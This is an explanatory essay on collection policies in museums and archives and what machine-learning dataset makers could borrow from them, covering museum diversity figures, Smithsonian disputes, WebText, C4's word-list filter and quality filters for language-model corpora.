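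Whether the result is unfair depends on the standard, as with the photographs of nurses. Of the museums' North American artists born since 1945, 3.9% were Black, compared with 2.3% of working American artists, according to Topaz and colleagues, and 12.6% of the population. Only 0.6% were Asian, although Asian Americans were 11.5% of working artists and 4.8% of the population. Women were 29.8%, compared with 43.3% of working artists. A museum could defend its figure for Black artists by comparing it with the share of working artists, but the figures for women and Asian Americans fall short by either standard.

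### What have museums been adding?

Recent acquisitions are a better test of a museum's present policy than its whole collection, which includes works that curators bought decades ago. The journalists Charlotte Burns and Julia Halperin have counted acquisitions in several reports. For the 2022 edition, they examined 339,969 objects that 31 American museums acquired between 2008 and 2020, according to Artnet News' *Exactly How Underrepresented Are Women and Black American Artists*. Women made 11% of the objects, Black Americans 2.2% and Black American women 0.5%. The figure for women was also 11% in the previous edition, which covered 26 museums up to 2018, Smithsonian Magazine reported.

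Artnet News' *Methodology* explains that the total includes every work that entered the collections. A Roman coin by an unknown engraver therefore lowers the percentage for women, and the 11% understates their share of works by known artists. But this can't explain why acquisitions of women's work peaked in 2009, during a period when many museums were announcing that they meant to diversify. Halperin told The Art Newspaper (2022) that the data showed "a lack of any kind of systemic change".

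Some changes in the figures have little to do with policy. The best year for Black American artists was 2015, largely because the National Gallery of Art took over the collection of the Corcoran Gallery, another Washington museum.

Gifts accounted for 71% of the women's works that museums acquired and 63% of the works by Black American artists, according to a preview of the same data in The Art Newspaper. A museum that reforms only its buying will therefore leave most of its intake unchanged. These shares don't prove that donors favour men more than curators do, since gifts may make up just as much of what museums acquire by men. Curators' purchases of women's work peaked in 2019, ten years after total acquisitions of their work. For Black American women, purchases outnumbered gifts by 56% to 44%.

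Some museums that set out to change have succeeded. The Dia Art Foundation, which shows art made since the 1960s, raised the number of works by women in its collection by 62.5% between 2008 and 2020, according to Art Basel. Contemporary museums as a group acquired 48.2% of their works from women, compared with 9% at encyclopaedic museums, which try to cover all periods and cultures.

### Baltimore's year of buying women

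The Baltimore Museum of Art tried a much more specific rule. It announced that in 2020, a century after American women won the vote, it would buy only works by women. According to news reports at the time, women had made about 4% of its roughly 95,000 objects. Its director, Christopher Bedford, argued that buying a painting by a woman now and then would not correct centuries of imbalance.

This policy is unusually easy to check because anyone with a list of the year's purchases could see whether the museum had followed it. Nobody can do that with a promise to become "more inclusive".

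It could hardly change the overall proportion, though. A 4% share is about 3,800 works by women. If the museum bought 100 more in a year, the share would rise to 4.1%. It would need 1,000 more to reach 5%, and more than 87,000 to reach half, assuming it acquired nothing by men in the meantime. But visitors see only a small part of any large collection, so a hundred well-chosen works could change what is on display much more than they change the overall share. A museum that wants to help living women artists might also care more about whom it pays this year than about the share of its collection made by women.

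One objection to the rule is that it judged works by the sex of the artist. It excluded a Black man whose work museums had neglected for decades along with the famous white men. Defenders could reply that earlier curators had favoured men for a century without announcing it, and that a one-year preference was a small correction. That is a good reply to a complaint on behalf of men in general, but it is less convincing for the neglected Black painter. A one-year rule is also easy to announce, and purchasing can go back to its old pattern afterwards.

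Later that year the museum planned to raise much more money by selling three paintings for $65 million, partly to buy work by women and artists of colour. Facing widespread scrutiny, it called off the sale hours before it was due to take place at Sotheby's, according to *Highlights from the Baltimore Museum of Art's 2025 Acquisitions*, reposted on updown.ru. Opponents of such sales fear that a museum that sells major works for a good cause will find it easier to sell others for worse ones. But if a museum of this size never sells anything, it can correct the proportions of its collection only over generations.

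The museum began diversifying its collection before the pledge and has continued since. Burns and Halperin name it among the leading collectors of work by Black American women between 2008 and 2020.

### Who decides what the Smithsonian shows?

Baltimore's director and trustees set the priorities themselves. At the Smithsonian Institution, which runs 21 national museums, the dispute is about who has the right to set them.

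On March 27, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History*, directing the vice president, who sits on the Smithsonian's governing board, to seek the removal of "improper ideology" from its museums. That August, White House officials began reviewing exhibitions at eight of them. On July 4, 2026, the White House published a 162-page report on one of these, the National Museum of American History (Stoilas, 2026, *White, patriarchal and Christian*). Three weeks later Trump ordered temporary signs directing visitors to the report, in which the White House accused the museum of putting ideology above historical fact (Hallas, 2026, *Trump orders warnings signs be put in front of Smithsonian*). Lonnie Bunch, the historian who headed the Smithsonian, had announced his retirement by September 11.

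In November a commuter on a Washington train photographed a White House staffer's laptop, which showed a draft "Smithsonian Institution Renewal Plan". ProPublica reported on November 23 that the plan listed 25 possible changes at the American history museum. The next day Chellie Pingree, a Democratic member of Congress from Maine, protested in a letter to the Smithsonian's Board of Regents. *Democrats Vow to Shield Smithsonian From Any Trump Overhaul* (Kroll, 2026) reports that she is due to chair the House subcommittee that controls the institution's funding and intends to investigate political pressure from the White House. As of late November the plan was still a draft.

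Supporters of the White House think the museum abandoned its duty first. Matthews (2026), in *White House Report Details the Wokeification of the Smithsonian American History Museum*, quotes the complaint that a revered public institution has traded "settled truths and basic history" for political activism. There is a democratic argument for this view, since taxpayers pay for much of the Smithsonian but do not elect its curators. If the curators' selections are slanted, voters can do little about it except through the politicians they choose. Elected officials have also long decided what national museums are for. Congress created the National Museum of African American History and Culture in 2003, for example, and few people regard that as interference.

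That argument supports giving elected governments a say in an institution's purpose, but it doesn't clearly extend to the wording of labels, and it doesn't settle which elected officials should have that say. Congress put the Smithsonian under a board of 17 regents, including the chief justice, the vice president, members of Congress and private citizens, so that no single officeholder would run it. Pingree was elected too, and she can also use the Smithsonian's budget to press her view.

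*The Electric Dr. Franklin*, an exhibition about Benjamin Franklin's electrical experiments that opened in 2021, explained that he had enslaved people before he became an abolitionist, according to Raw Story's *How the Smithsonian became the latest front in Trump's culture war* (2026). Franklin did enslave people, but a critic could still say that this doesn't belong in an exhibition about electricity, and a curator could answer that it helps visitors understand whose labour gave him the time to experiment. They disagree about relevance and emphasis, so checking the facts more carefully won't resolve it.

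Suppose an official told the curator to remove the statement. A published policy requiring exhibitions to be accurate would give her grounds to refuse to display something false, but it would not clearly protect a true statement that someone finds irrelevant. A policy saying that exhibitions on the founding period should cover slavery would protect it better. Few policies are that definite. In Sauer's survey, only one repository in 50 described its policy as very specific. The Smithsonian's disputes have also been mainly about exhibitions and leadership, which an ordinary collecting policy barely covers.

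Even a very specific policy would protect staff only from people who can't rewrite it. That usually includes donors, but not a university's administrators or the Smithsonian's regents, and a museum that depends on public money may change its policy before anyone orders it to. Staff can also misuse this protection. A curator who cites a policy to refuse a president could also cite it to refuse the descendants of the people Franklin enslaved.

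Publishing the policy still makes both kinds of refusal easier to challenge. The descendants could quote the museum's stated purpose and ask why their ancestors were missing. If the regents changed that purpose under pressure, anyone with the earlier text could show what they had removed.

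## What could machine learning borrow from archives and museums?

Archivists start from a subject they have promised to document and then look for material on it. In 2020 Jo and Gebru proposed that machine learning researchers do the same. Dataset makers tend to start from whatever is already online. Among the titles accepted for a language-technology conference in 2019, Jo and Gebru counted at least seven about Twitter, another five about social media text and nine more about online news. As a result, people missing from a training dataset usually have no published purpose to cite when they object, whereas people left out by a museum do.

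### From "laissez-faire" to "interventionist"

Jo and Gebru place ways of collecting on a scale by how much central supervision they involve. Programs that copy web pages or images from the photo-sharing site Flickr in bulk are at the "laissez-faire" end. Community archives, run by the people they document, are in the middle. Curated archives such as Hoover, whose staff turn away whatever doesn't fit the mission, are at the "interventionist" end. Jo and Gebru don't think any one point on the scale suits every project.

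The scale measures supervision, not selectiveness. A program that copies millions of web pages excludes people who never write online, just as an archivist excludes people by declining their papers. But nobody running the program has to decide to exclude them or record that decision.

From archives they draw five lessons for machine learning:

- On consent, collectors should reach out to under-represented groups, and let contributors describe their own material and say how sensitive it is.
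- On inclusivity, each dataset should have a mission statement and stay open, so that outsiders can add material that fits.
- On power, institutions of different sizes should form consortia to share data and costs.
- On transparency, several people should review the material and keep a record of what they add or remove.
- On ethics and privacy, data collection should become a full-time profession with a code of conduct that somebody enforces.

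One model for machine learning is Mukurtu, a platform where indigenous communities upload photographs and documents, flag the sensitive ones and decide who may see them. Most crowdsourcing for machine learning instead asks people to choose from labels that the researchers have fixed. Jo and Gebru point out that such labels date quickly. The US census, for example, offered three racial categories in 1860 and eight in 1890, including "Quadroon" and "Octoroon".

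The lesson on ethics depends on a professional membership that has no equivalent for engineers who assemble training data. An archivist who breaks the code of conduct can be removed from her professional body, which gives her a reason to refuse an employer who asks her to break it.

Consortia have a mixed record, as Jo and Gebru admit. Libraries have used them for decades to share subscriptions and storage, but critics have complained of delay, unnecessary committees and new imbalances of power between members. Companies that make money from their data also have less reason to share it than libraries have to share books.

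### WebText, with and without a mission

Jo and Gebru try out the lessons on WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and kept a page if the post linking to it had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. This gave them 8 million documents, or about 40 gigabytes of text. They avoided forums on a blocklist of sexually explicit or offensive content, and removed Wikipedia articles because these appeared in the tests they planned to use on the model.

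Reddit's voters in effect did the appraisal for WebText. A 2013 survey found that American Reddit users were more likely than others to be male, urban and in their late teens or twenties, so the dataset mostly contains pages that interested such people. Votes are also a doubtful sign of quality, because some come from automated accounts.

In their mission statement for WebText, Jo and Gebru write that the dataset aims to gather a large amount of language from many contexts to improve GPT-2, and that it is for research, not commercial use. They describe WebText as "completely non-interventionist" apart from its rules on votes and Wikipedia.

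Readers would have known from this statement what to expect, but it would hardly have changed the contents, because any page with three votes fits the mission. The restriction on commercial use is firmer, though it would have bound only people who accepted it. OpenAI never released WebText, but other people rebuilt it as OpenWebText, as Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) recount in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*. Developers then trained further models on the copy and added it to The Pile, a larger dataset used to train many more.

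Jo and Gebru's second mission statement would have made more difference. It is for a complementary dataset of American English from people who seldom write online, with a focus on colloquial speech across class, education, age and immigration status. Their collection policy lists the gaps in WebText, which are older generations, women, places with little internet access, rural areas and immigrant neighbourhoods. Collectors would first check whether community archives already hold suitable recordings, then send staff or self-recording kits to the places still missing to record interviews and oral histories.

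Recording the interviews would be slow. People speak about 150 words a minute, so an hour of interviews yields roughly 9,000 words. WebText's 40 gigabytes contain about 6.7 billion words, and interviews amounting to 1% of that would take some 7,400 hours to record. Jo and Gebru recommend such a supplement where developers want a model of English in general, not for every language dataset, and WebText's makers may only have wanted to test a technique.

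### What museums add

Archives mainly offer lessons about collecting. Huang and Liem look at how people later interpret the material and present it to an audience, and they take three principles from museums.

Machine learning could borrow the cultural humility that archives and museums ask of curators. For a dataset, this would mean writing the selection policy on the assumption that the dataset reflects one of several views of the world, and that this view may need to change.

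Machine learning could also borrow situational interpretation, which means explaining the same object differently to different audiences. The New-York Historical Society exhibited a painting of a carriage driver with two texts, one by a curator about the painter and the history of carriage tours in Central Park, and one by a working carriage driver about driving there in spring. This is hard to do in supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples. If ten people label the painting and the developers keep only the most common answer, the driver's memories will be lost. If the developers put every answer into a single list of tags, the program may treat "spring in the park" as something visible in the brushstrokes. Huang and Liem suggest keeping parallel sets of labels and recording whose view each set represents.

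They apply the same idea to labels that have become offensive. After critics exposed insulting categories of people in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labeled pictures, its makers deleted those categories. The makers of another collection, Tiny Images, took all of it offline. Huang and Liem accept that removal stops new programs from learning the insults, but it also prevents researchers from tracing what older programs learned from them. The Rijksmuseum could correct Isabella's title and keep the old ones in its files. Dataset makers could similarly withdraw a category from general use and keep a copy for researchers, although someone would have to control access.

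The third principle is community participation. Many members of minority groups already help build datasets, but as low-paid workers who apply standard labels and are not asked for their opinions. In Rotterdam, by contrast, the residents' committee set the criteria. Huang and Liem therefore prefer citizen science, in which participants help shape a whole project, to crowdsourcing, in which they carry out a project designed by someone else. They also repeat a warning against "participation-washing", where a community does the work and a more powerful organisation gets the benefit.

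### How a policy differs from a datasheet

Machine learning researchers already have a standard way to document data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and what others should use it for. One question is whether a sample is representative of a larger set and, if not, why not. A datasheet can therefore record a deliberate bias and the reason for it.

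A collection policy commits a dataset's makers to choices in advance, while a datasheet describes their choices afterward. Suppose a company gathers 1,000 photographs of nurses, and 300 show women. If its datasheet accurately reports that number, the company has done what a datasheet requires. But if its policy promised at least 500, anyone who reads both documents can see that the company broke the policy.

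Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read all the datasheet questions before they collect anything, in the hope that some will change their plans. But the makers answer the questions about contents only after collecting the data. Jo and Gebru, who compare machine learning with archives, match datasheets with archivists' appraisal records. Their nearest equivalent to an archive's collection policy is a model's objective.

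Many popular datasets lack even a good description. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 of them, 25 from each of four websites. About 57% gave a purpose and 53% explained how the data had been collected. Only two datasets named uses to avoid. Of the 38 with data about people, 5% reported whether those people had consented. Some of the missing information may be in academic papers, which Rondina and colleagues left out because they wanted to know what a person downloading the data would see.

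They also found that people fill in what a website asks for. All 25 datasets from one site and 23 of the 25 from another had links to work that used them, but none from the other two sites did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that no registry should admit a training dataset without a datasheet, and this finding supports that rule. A registry could also require a collection policy.

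### A draft policy for spoken English

Suppose a university team wants to build a corpus, or body of recordings and transcripts, on which developers can train programs that turn speech into text. The team cares about regional speakers, whom such programs may transcribe badly if they have heard few of them. Its policy might fit on a page:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Mission | To help programs transcribe everyday English as people speak it in the Ozarks, the Mississippi Delta, northern Maine and south Texas. |
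| Scope | Unscripted talk, mostly in English, recorded since 2010, by adults who have lived in the region for at least ten years. |
| Depth by group | 250 hours from each region. Of these, at least 60 from people over 65, 60 from people with no education beyond high school, and 50 from people who grew up speaking another language at home. One speaker may count towards several groups. No more than two hours from any speaker. |
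| Exclusions | Performances, synthetic voices, confidential conversations such as medical appointments, and any recording whose speakers have not agreed in writing to its use in training AI. |
| Decisions | A panel that includes a resident of each region decides on offers. It must give written reasons for any exception to this policy. |
| Record of refusals | For each offer refused in whole or in part: the date, source, number of hours, clause applied and person responsible. The team publishes the record every year, without speakers' names. |
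| Review | By December 1, 2028. |

The numbers are invented, and another team could defend different ones. They let outsiders check whether the team has done what it promised.

The first offer comes from a historical society in northern Maine, which has 300 hours of interviews with 150 retired loggers, recorded in 2013. The region, date and ages fit, but the loggers signed a form allowing "research and education" without AI in mind. The team writes to all 150, and 45 agree, which brings in 90 hours. The other 210 hours go in the record of refusals. The 90 hours also meet the target for people over 65 in Maine, although nearly all the speakers are men. The policy sets no minimum for women because its writers didn't think of one. The panel can take 40 hours, keep looking for older women, and propose a new clause at the review.

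Next, a radio company offers 20,000 free hours of talk shows by 90 local hosts. If the team accepted everything, radio hosts would make up about 95% of the finished corpus. The limit of two hours per speaker reduces this to 180 hours at most, less than 1% of the offer. The team also has to cut out the callers, who never gave their consent. Without a written limit, a team under pressure to report a large corpus might well have accepted all of it.

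The hardest offer to judge comes from a community college in south Texas. It has 120 hours of conversation between bilingual students, who have all agreed to its use. They speak mostly English in 50 hours and switch between English and Spanish, often within a sentence, in the other 70. The panel reads "mostly in English" literally, so it takes the 50 hours and refuses the rest. The corpus now meets its target for people who grew up with another language, and a datasheet would truthfully report the 50 hours. Only the record of refusals shows that the policy has excluded the way many of these people talk. The panel can decide at the review whether the mission covers such speech.

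### Eight million documents and nobody to read them

One objection is that archivists' methods can't work at the scale of machine learning. Spending one minute on each document in WebText would take about 74 years of full-time work. Desai and colleagues list a later dataset 135 times as large, which would take about 10,000 years. Jo and Gebru concede that staff, documentation and planned collecting are expensive, and hope that consortia will share the cost.

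Archivists don't read every record they appraise. They sampled the FBI's files, and Cook's macro-appraisal lets them appraise records without opening most files. Dataset makers can similarly appraise sources instead of documents. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, and a committee could discuss those sources in a few meetings.

However, appraising sources leaves their contents unexamined. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) analyses more than a million volumes from Harvard's library, an impeccable source by most standards, and warns of racist, sexist and colonial language in the historical texts. Developers choose within sources using filters, which are automatic rules for keeping or discarding text. Desai and colleagues regard this as appraisal too, since a filter for "quality" reflects somebody's view of good writing. They suggest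 asking the people affected to help set the criteria, which a program could then apply to any number of documents.

Developers would still need to check the filter's results. They could take a random sample of 400 discarded documents and have people judge how many the filter should have kept. The estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. At a minute per document, the reading would take less than seven hours, so lack of time is a poor excuse for skipping it. However, 400 documents would be too few to catch a rare kind of error.

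### Who gets to choose?

Jo and Gebru also admit that highly selective collecting concentrates power in the selectors and exposes them to political and social pressure. They answer that having several layers of reviewers spreads power more widely than leaving the selection to one engineer.

How far review spreads power depends on who the reviewers are. Four layers of employees who report to the same executive don't spread it very far. But people select the data with or without a written policy. Reddit's voters chose the pages in WebText, and OpenAI's researchers chose Reddit, the three-vote threshold and the blocklist. A written policy mostly makes that power easier to see and dispute.

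Bringing in outsiders, like the regional residents on the corpus team's panel, helps more. But Desai and colleagues warn that participation can further burden marginalised people, who may have to explain repeatedly why a filter offends them. A project that wants their judgement should at least pay for it and be prepared to follow it. A written policy helps somewhat against political pressure but, as with museums, only if the people applying the pressure can't rewrite it.

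### Companies are not archives

Archives preserve memory, while most companies build datasets to make products. Jo and Gebru note that commercial funding encourages developers to focus on internet users and consumers and to keep their datasets private.

A collection policy can be just as useful when it serves a commercial aim instead of public memory. Jane Austen's House has a narrow purpose and a strict rule that follows from it. A company that makes dictation software for American doctors could likewise promise to record doctors with a wide range of accents and specialties, and nobody else.

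It is hard to persuade the company to publish the policy, because that would help its rivals and give critics a standard to hold it to. Small firms may also find the work harder to afford than large ones. Archives have weaker reasons for secrecy, yet many don't put their policies online either. Cushing, Little and Osti (2026), in *Reciprocal Collaboration*, call Jo and Gebru's paper one of the most notable of its kind, but report that computing researchers have taken up little of what the humanities and social sciences offer. Companies probably won't publish their policies voluntarily, but customers could press them to. Hospitals, for example, could refuse to buy dictation software without seeing whose voices its makers had set out to record.

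### A model keeps no labels

A visitor to the Rijksmuseum sees "Isabella" with a label beside it. A language model has no such labels for its training documents, because training turns millions of them into adjustments to the same set of numbers. *Memory Without Origin* (Lo, 2026) describes a researcher who asks an AI system about a historical collection and gets a specific answer, but can't find out which documents it came from or whether the community that entrusted them to the archive ever agreed to this use. Lo, who runs the University of Virginia's libraries, thinks training breaks the chain of custody that archivists are responsible for maintaining.

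This is the most serious difference between a model and a museum, and documentation only partly makes up for it. Lo distinguishes logging which materials went into training from tracing a particular answer back to its source. Developers can already log training materials, but tracing a trained model's answers gives only "probabilistic approximations". Tracing is possible with retrieval systems, which search a collection when a user asks a question and cite what they find. These systems also let the archive withdraw an item later.

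Training is also hard to reverse. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) reports that methods for making a model forget particular data often fail or damage the model in other ways, and concludes that early choices about data have long-term consequences. A museum can transfer a mistaken acquisition to another museum, but developers may have to retrain their model, so a policy that prevents mistakes matters more to them than to a curator.

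The protocol that Lo's university developed permits retrieval and supervised research, but by default does not let companies train models on collections that are sensitive, restricted by donors or linked to particular communities. This protects the people who entrusted their records to an archive. It also conflicts with Jo and Gebru's plan, because they would look first to community archives for the voices missing from WebText. If careful archives refuse to let companies train on their records while less careful websites allow it, models will learn about these communities mainly from outsiders. The communities should make this choice, and some will reasonably prefer being left out of the training data to losing control of their records.

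### The lesson archivists would put first

Many archivists think these proposals neglect provenance, the main thing their profession has to teach. *AI & Archives*, the introduction to a special issue from Cambridge University Press, describes an "archival turn" in AI research that has made provenance an ethical and political concern. But AI researchers use the word more narrowly than archivists do, mostly to mean where a text came from, who owns the rights and what the licence allows. Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance, even in this narrower sense.

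Archivists consider a record's whole context, which some understand very broadly. The archivist Tom Nesmith gives the example of a journal that a Canadian fur trader kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. An ordinary description would name the trader and his employer. Nesmith also includes the Aboriginal communities that the practice of writing on birchbark came from, the trader's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family who kept the journal, and the editors who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999. All of them affected what a reader can now learn from the journal.

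WebText lost most of this kind of context. A page that Reddit users shared to mock it looks the same in the dataset as one they admired. Jo and Gebru note that there is no record of which forums the links came from, or of when OpenAI's researchers collected them. Nobody could write a history of each of 8 million pages, but the forum, date, score and address of each discussion were available when the researchers collected the links. At about 200 bytes a page, these would have added 1.6 gigabytes to the dataset's 40. Researchers could then have removed a forum found to be full of automated votes, or checked whether a particular habit of the model came from one community's pages.

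Archives could teach machine learning to explain how a collection was formed, but they don't always do this themselves. *New Open-Access Article* (Pejathaya, 2026) summarises the work of Frances Corry, of the University of Pittsburgh, who asks whether the documentation developed for AI datasets could help archives tell readers the story behind a collection as well as what is in it. A finding aid may list 40 boxes of a family's letters without mentioning that the donor burned the ones about a divorce. Someone filling in a datasheet is asked directly whether anything is missing, and why.

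## How are datasets for today's language models selected?

The draft policy for spoken English began with a mission, which then guided the search for recordings. Developers of large language models usually start with a copy of a large part of the web and discard most of it. They do most of the selecting with automatic rules, often without explaining a rule's purpose. The leading AI companies publish little about their training data, so the best evidence comes from public corpora whose makers have released the text, the rules or both.

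### From a crawl to a corpus

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Most of this text comes from crawls, in which a program follows links across the web and copies the pages it reaches. A foundation called Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, and many developers use these crawls as raw material.

Suppose a web crawl picks up a retired cook's blog post about baking beans in a hole in the ground. The post has a list of ingredients, six sentences of instructions and a rude joke about tinned beans.

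Many developers check a page's address before they process its text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains, combined with a score for addresses that contain suspicious words. Such lists may have been made for other purposes. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), the corpus's list of adult sites came from a collection usually used to control internet access in schools. The list includes several social networks because their users can post adult material. If a developer's list covers the site that hosts the cook's blog, the filter excludes the post.

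A program then strips out menus and advertisements and estimates the language of each page. C4, an English corpus that Google researchers made from a single crawl, kept only pages with an estimated probability of at least 99% of being in English. Its makers also dropped every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark, and every page with fewer than five sentences. The cook's instructions for burying the pot would pass, but the ingredients would be missing from the training data, because few people put a full stop after "two pounds of dried beans".

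Next, developers score the remaining pages with a quality filter and discard those with low scores. They also remove near-copies, since a popular recipe may appear on dozens of websites. *The Common Pile v0.1* treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-token sequences.

Finally, developers decide how often the model will train on text from each source. Suppose a corpus is 90% web pages and 10% textbooks. If the model trains on each textbook six times and each web page once, textbooks make up 60 parts in 150, or 40%, of its training text. Pollsters weight their samples similarly, but they take their target proportions from a census, whereas developers usually base theirs on test scores.

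In the RefinedWeb pipeline, the language check, the quality rules and the removal of duplicates each roughly halved the data, leaving about one page in eight. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that 33.2% of pages that had already passed a language check also passed the rules of FineWeb, a 2024 corpus, and 46.8% passed those of C4.

### The word list behind C4

C4 also excludes any page that contained a word from a public list of offensive terms. The list was originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where a false match removes only one suggestion. In C4, a false match removed the whole page.

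Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the word list had removed from C4 and published the dataset in three versions. The version filtered only by language has 1.4 trillion tokens. Applying every rule but the word list leaves 198 billion, and adding the word list leaves 156 billion.

The list removed 8% of the documents (about 30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. A longer text has more chances to include a listed word. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, a 400-word page would have a 4% chance of containing one, and a 50,000-word novel would almost certainly contain one.

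Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. They also read 50 discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the documents in that small sample were therefore offensive or sexual, but the list also discarded many harmless pages, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

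Dodge and colleagues used a program developed on tweets to estimate which variety of English each document was in. The word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in what the program calls Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are rough because the program may misjudge documents longer than tweets, but the gap is very large.

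Even so, the word list doesn't explain most of the shortage. African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus, and it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. The rest of the shortage came from the crawl, the other rules or how people write on web pages. The corpus is also geographically uneven. About half of a sample of C4's pages came from servers in the United States, while India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many. Websites often use servers abroad, so this probably understates India's share, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

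Dodge and colleagues advised against filtering with word lists and asked the makers of web corpora to document what they exclude as well as what they include. The version of C4 without the word list partly meets this request, because it lets outsiders see what the list removed. The record of refusals in the draft policy for spoken English serves the same purpose.

### School newspapers and the idea of quality

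OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, partly on text from a web crawl that it had filtered for quality. To do this, its researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to distinguish reference texts such as Wikipedia and books from random web pages. The classifier gave high scores to pages that resembled the reference texts. The researchers cited Wikipedia as an example of high quality but didn't define the term.

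In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and linked each school to data about its area. The filter gave higher average scores to articles from larger schools and from schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas.

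Each factor had a modest effect. Doubling the value of local homes was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. But the effects add up. One school might have 2,000 pupils in a wholly urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. Another might have 250 pupils in a county that is 80% rural, where homes cost $100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees. By the study's estimates, the first school's articles would score about 13 points higher.

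The difference in scores doesn't necessarily change what a developer keeps, because that also depends on the cut-off. The factors together explain only about 14% of the variation between schools. The comparison of schools also didn't adjust for the length or subject of their articles, both of which affect the score. Among opinion pieces, each doubling of length added 9 points, and articles about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. A small rural paper that runs short pieces about the harvest supper would score badly for reasons that have little to do with its writers' backgrounds, but their writing would still be less likely to get into a corpus.

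The filter's higher scores for text from well-funded schools don't necessarily mean that those schools produce better writing. The filter seems to measure how much a text resembles news, books and encyclopedias, which is useful if a developer wants that style but is not the same as quality. Gururangan and colleagues tested it against other ideas of quality and found that it gave much the same scores to reliable and unreliable news sites. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the score depended much more on the question the candidate was answering than on the examiners' marks. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction.

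### How developers filter now

Developers have since changed both tools. *Anti-AI in the Wild* lists steps for FineWeb that include a check of web addresses but no list of forbidden words. This avoids the worst of C4's mistakes, because a medical page is no longer removed for containing one word. But blocking addresses can also exclude some people more than others if the list covers whole social networks, where many people write as they talk.

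Quality filters now often rely on other AI models. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. For FineWeb-Edu, developers used Meta's model Llama 3 to rate the educational value of web pages, then trained a small program to imitate its ratings. For DCLM, another corpus, developers trained a program to recognise pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

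"Educational value" is a better standard than "quality" because a critic can dispute it. The cook could argue that knowing how to bake beans is educational. She would find it harder to dispute a program's comparison of her post with GPT-4's conversations, since nobody has said why those conversations are the right standard.

Wettig and colleagues also found that quality filters change the subject matter of a corpus even when developers don't intend it. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, and trained small models on different selections. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. Matching the filter's mix of topics and formats, without scoring individual pages, achieved up to 84% of that gain. A developer who uses such a filter to remove bad pages may therefore largely be replacing pages on some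 topics, such as fashion, with pages on others, such as science.

When Wettig and colleagues chose the mix deliberately, the best one depended on the test. For MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, they needed much more science, history and health. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, they needed more pages on hobbies, home and beauty, and many more tutorials. Combining a mix aimed at both tests with the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average on the nine tests to 56.2%. Developers who select this way do have a purpose, which is to raise scores, but their choice of tests then indirectly determines how much text on each subject a model is trained on.

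Text that a filter scores highly isn't always more useful, either. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which selecting web pages for their resemblance to reference texts did no better than choosing them at random. In others, unfiltered text became more useful than filtered text once a model had trained on the filtered text several times. These experiments used fairly small models, so the results may differ for the largest ones.

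### Filtering as archival appraisal

Desai and colleagues regard filtering as a kind of archival appraisal. The main difference, in their view, is that archivists usually record their principles and most developers don't. They compare four corpora and show that developers have handled the same problems differently.

| Corpus | Size in terabytes | Test of quality | Treatment of offensive text |
|---|---|---|---|
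| WebText | 0.04 | votes on Reddit | blocked some sites |
| The Pile | 0.8 | a standard tool for crawled pages, none for other sources | mostly documented it instead of removing it |
| ROOTS | 1.6 | rules against repetition, stray code and pages written for search engines | removed documents with a high share of flagged words |
| Dolma | 5.4 | rules borrowed from earlier projects | used different filters for different sources |

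The rule for ROOTS is more careful than C4's, since it would keep a novel with one swear word in 50,000 but remove a page that consisted mostly of insults. The Pile came closest to archivists' usual practice of keeping offensive records and describing them. Archivists also consult the people whom the records insult, and sometimes annotate the documents. Annotations work well for readers who see them, but a language model keeps no such labels, so a developer has a stronger reason than an archivist to leave some text out.

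Filtering a dataset also differs from archival appraisal because an archivist who rejects a file may be destroying the only copy, whereas a filtered web page usually stays online. Omitting a page is therefore less serious for the historical record, but the people who wrote it still have no influence on the model.

Including something can be harder to undo than excluding it. Academic researchers assembled BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels, to train a model that compared sentences. Google reused it for its language model BERT, as did other developers for their own models. Critics later pointed to problematic content and probable copyright violations. The original researchers no longer distribute the collection, but copies are still available. To allow corrections, Dolma's makers invite people to request the removal of personal information and plan to update the corpus in response.

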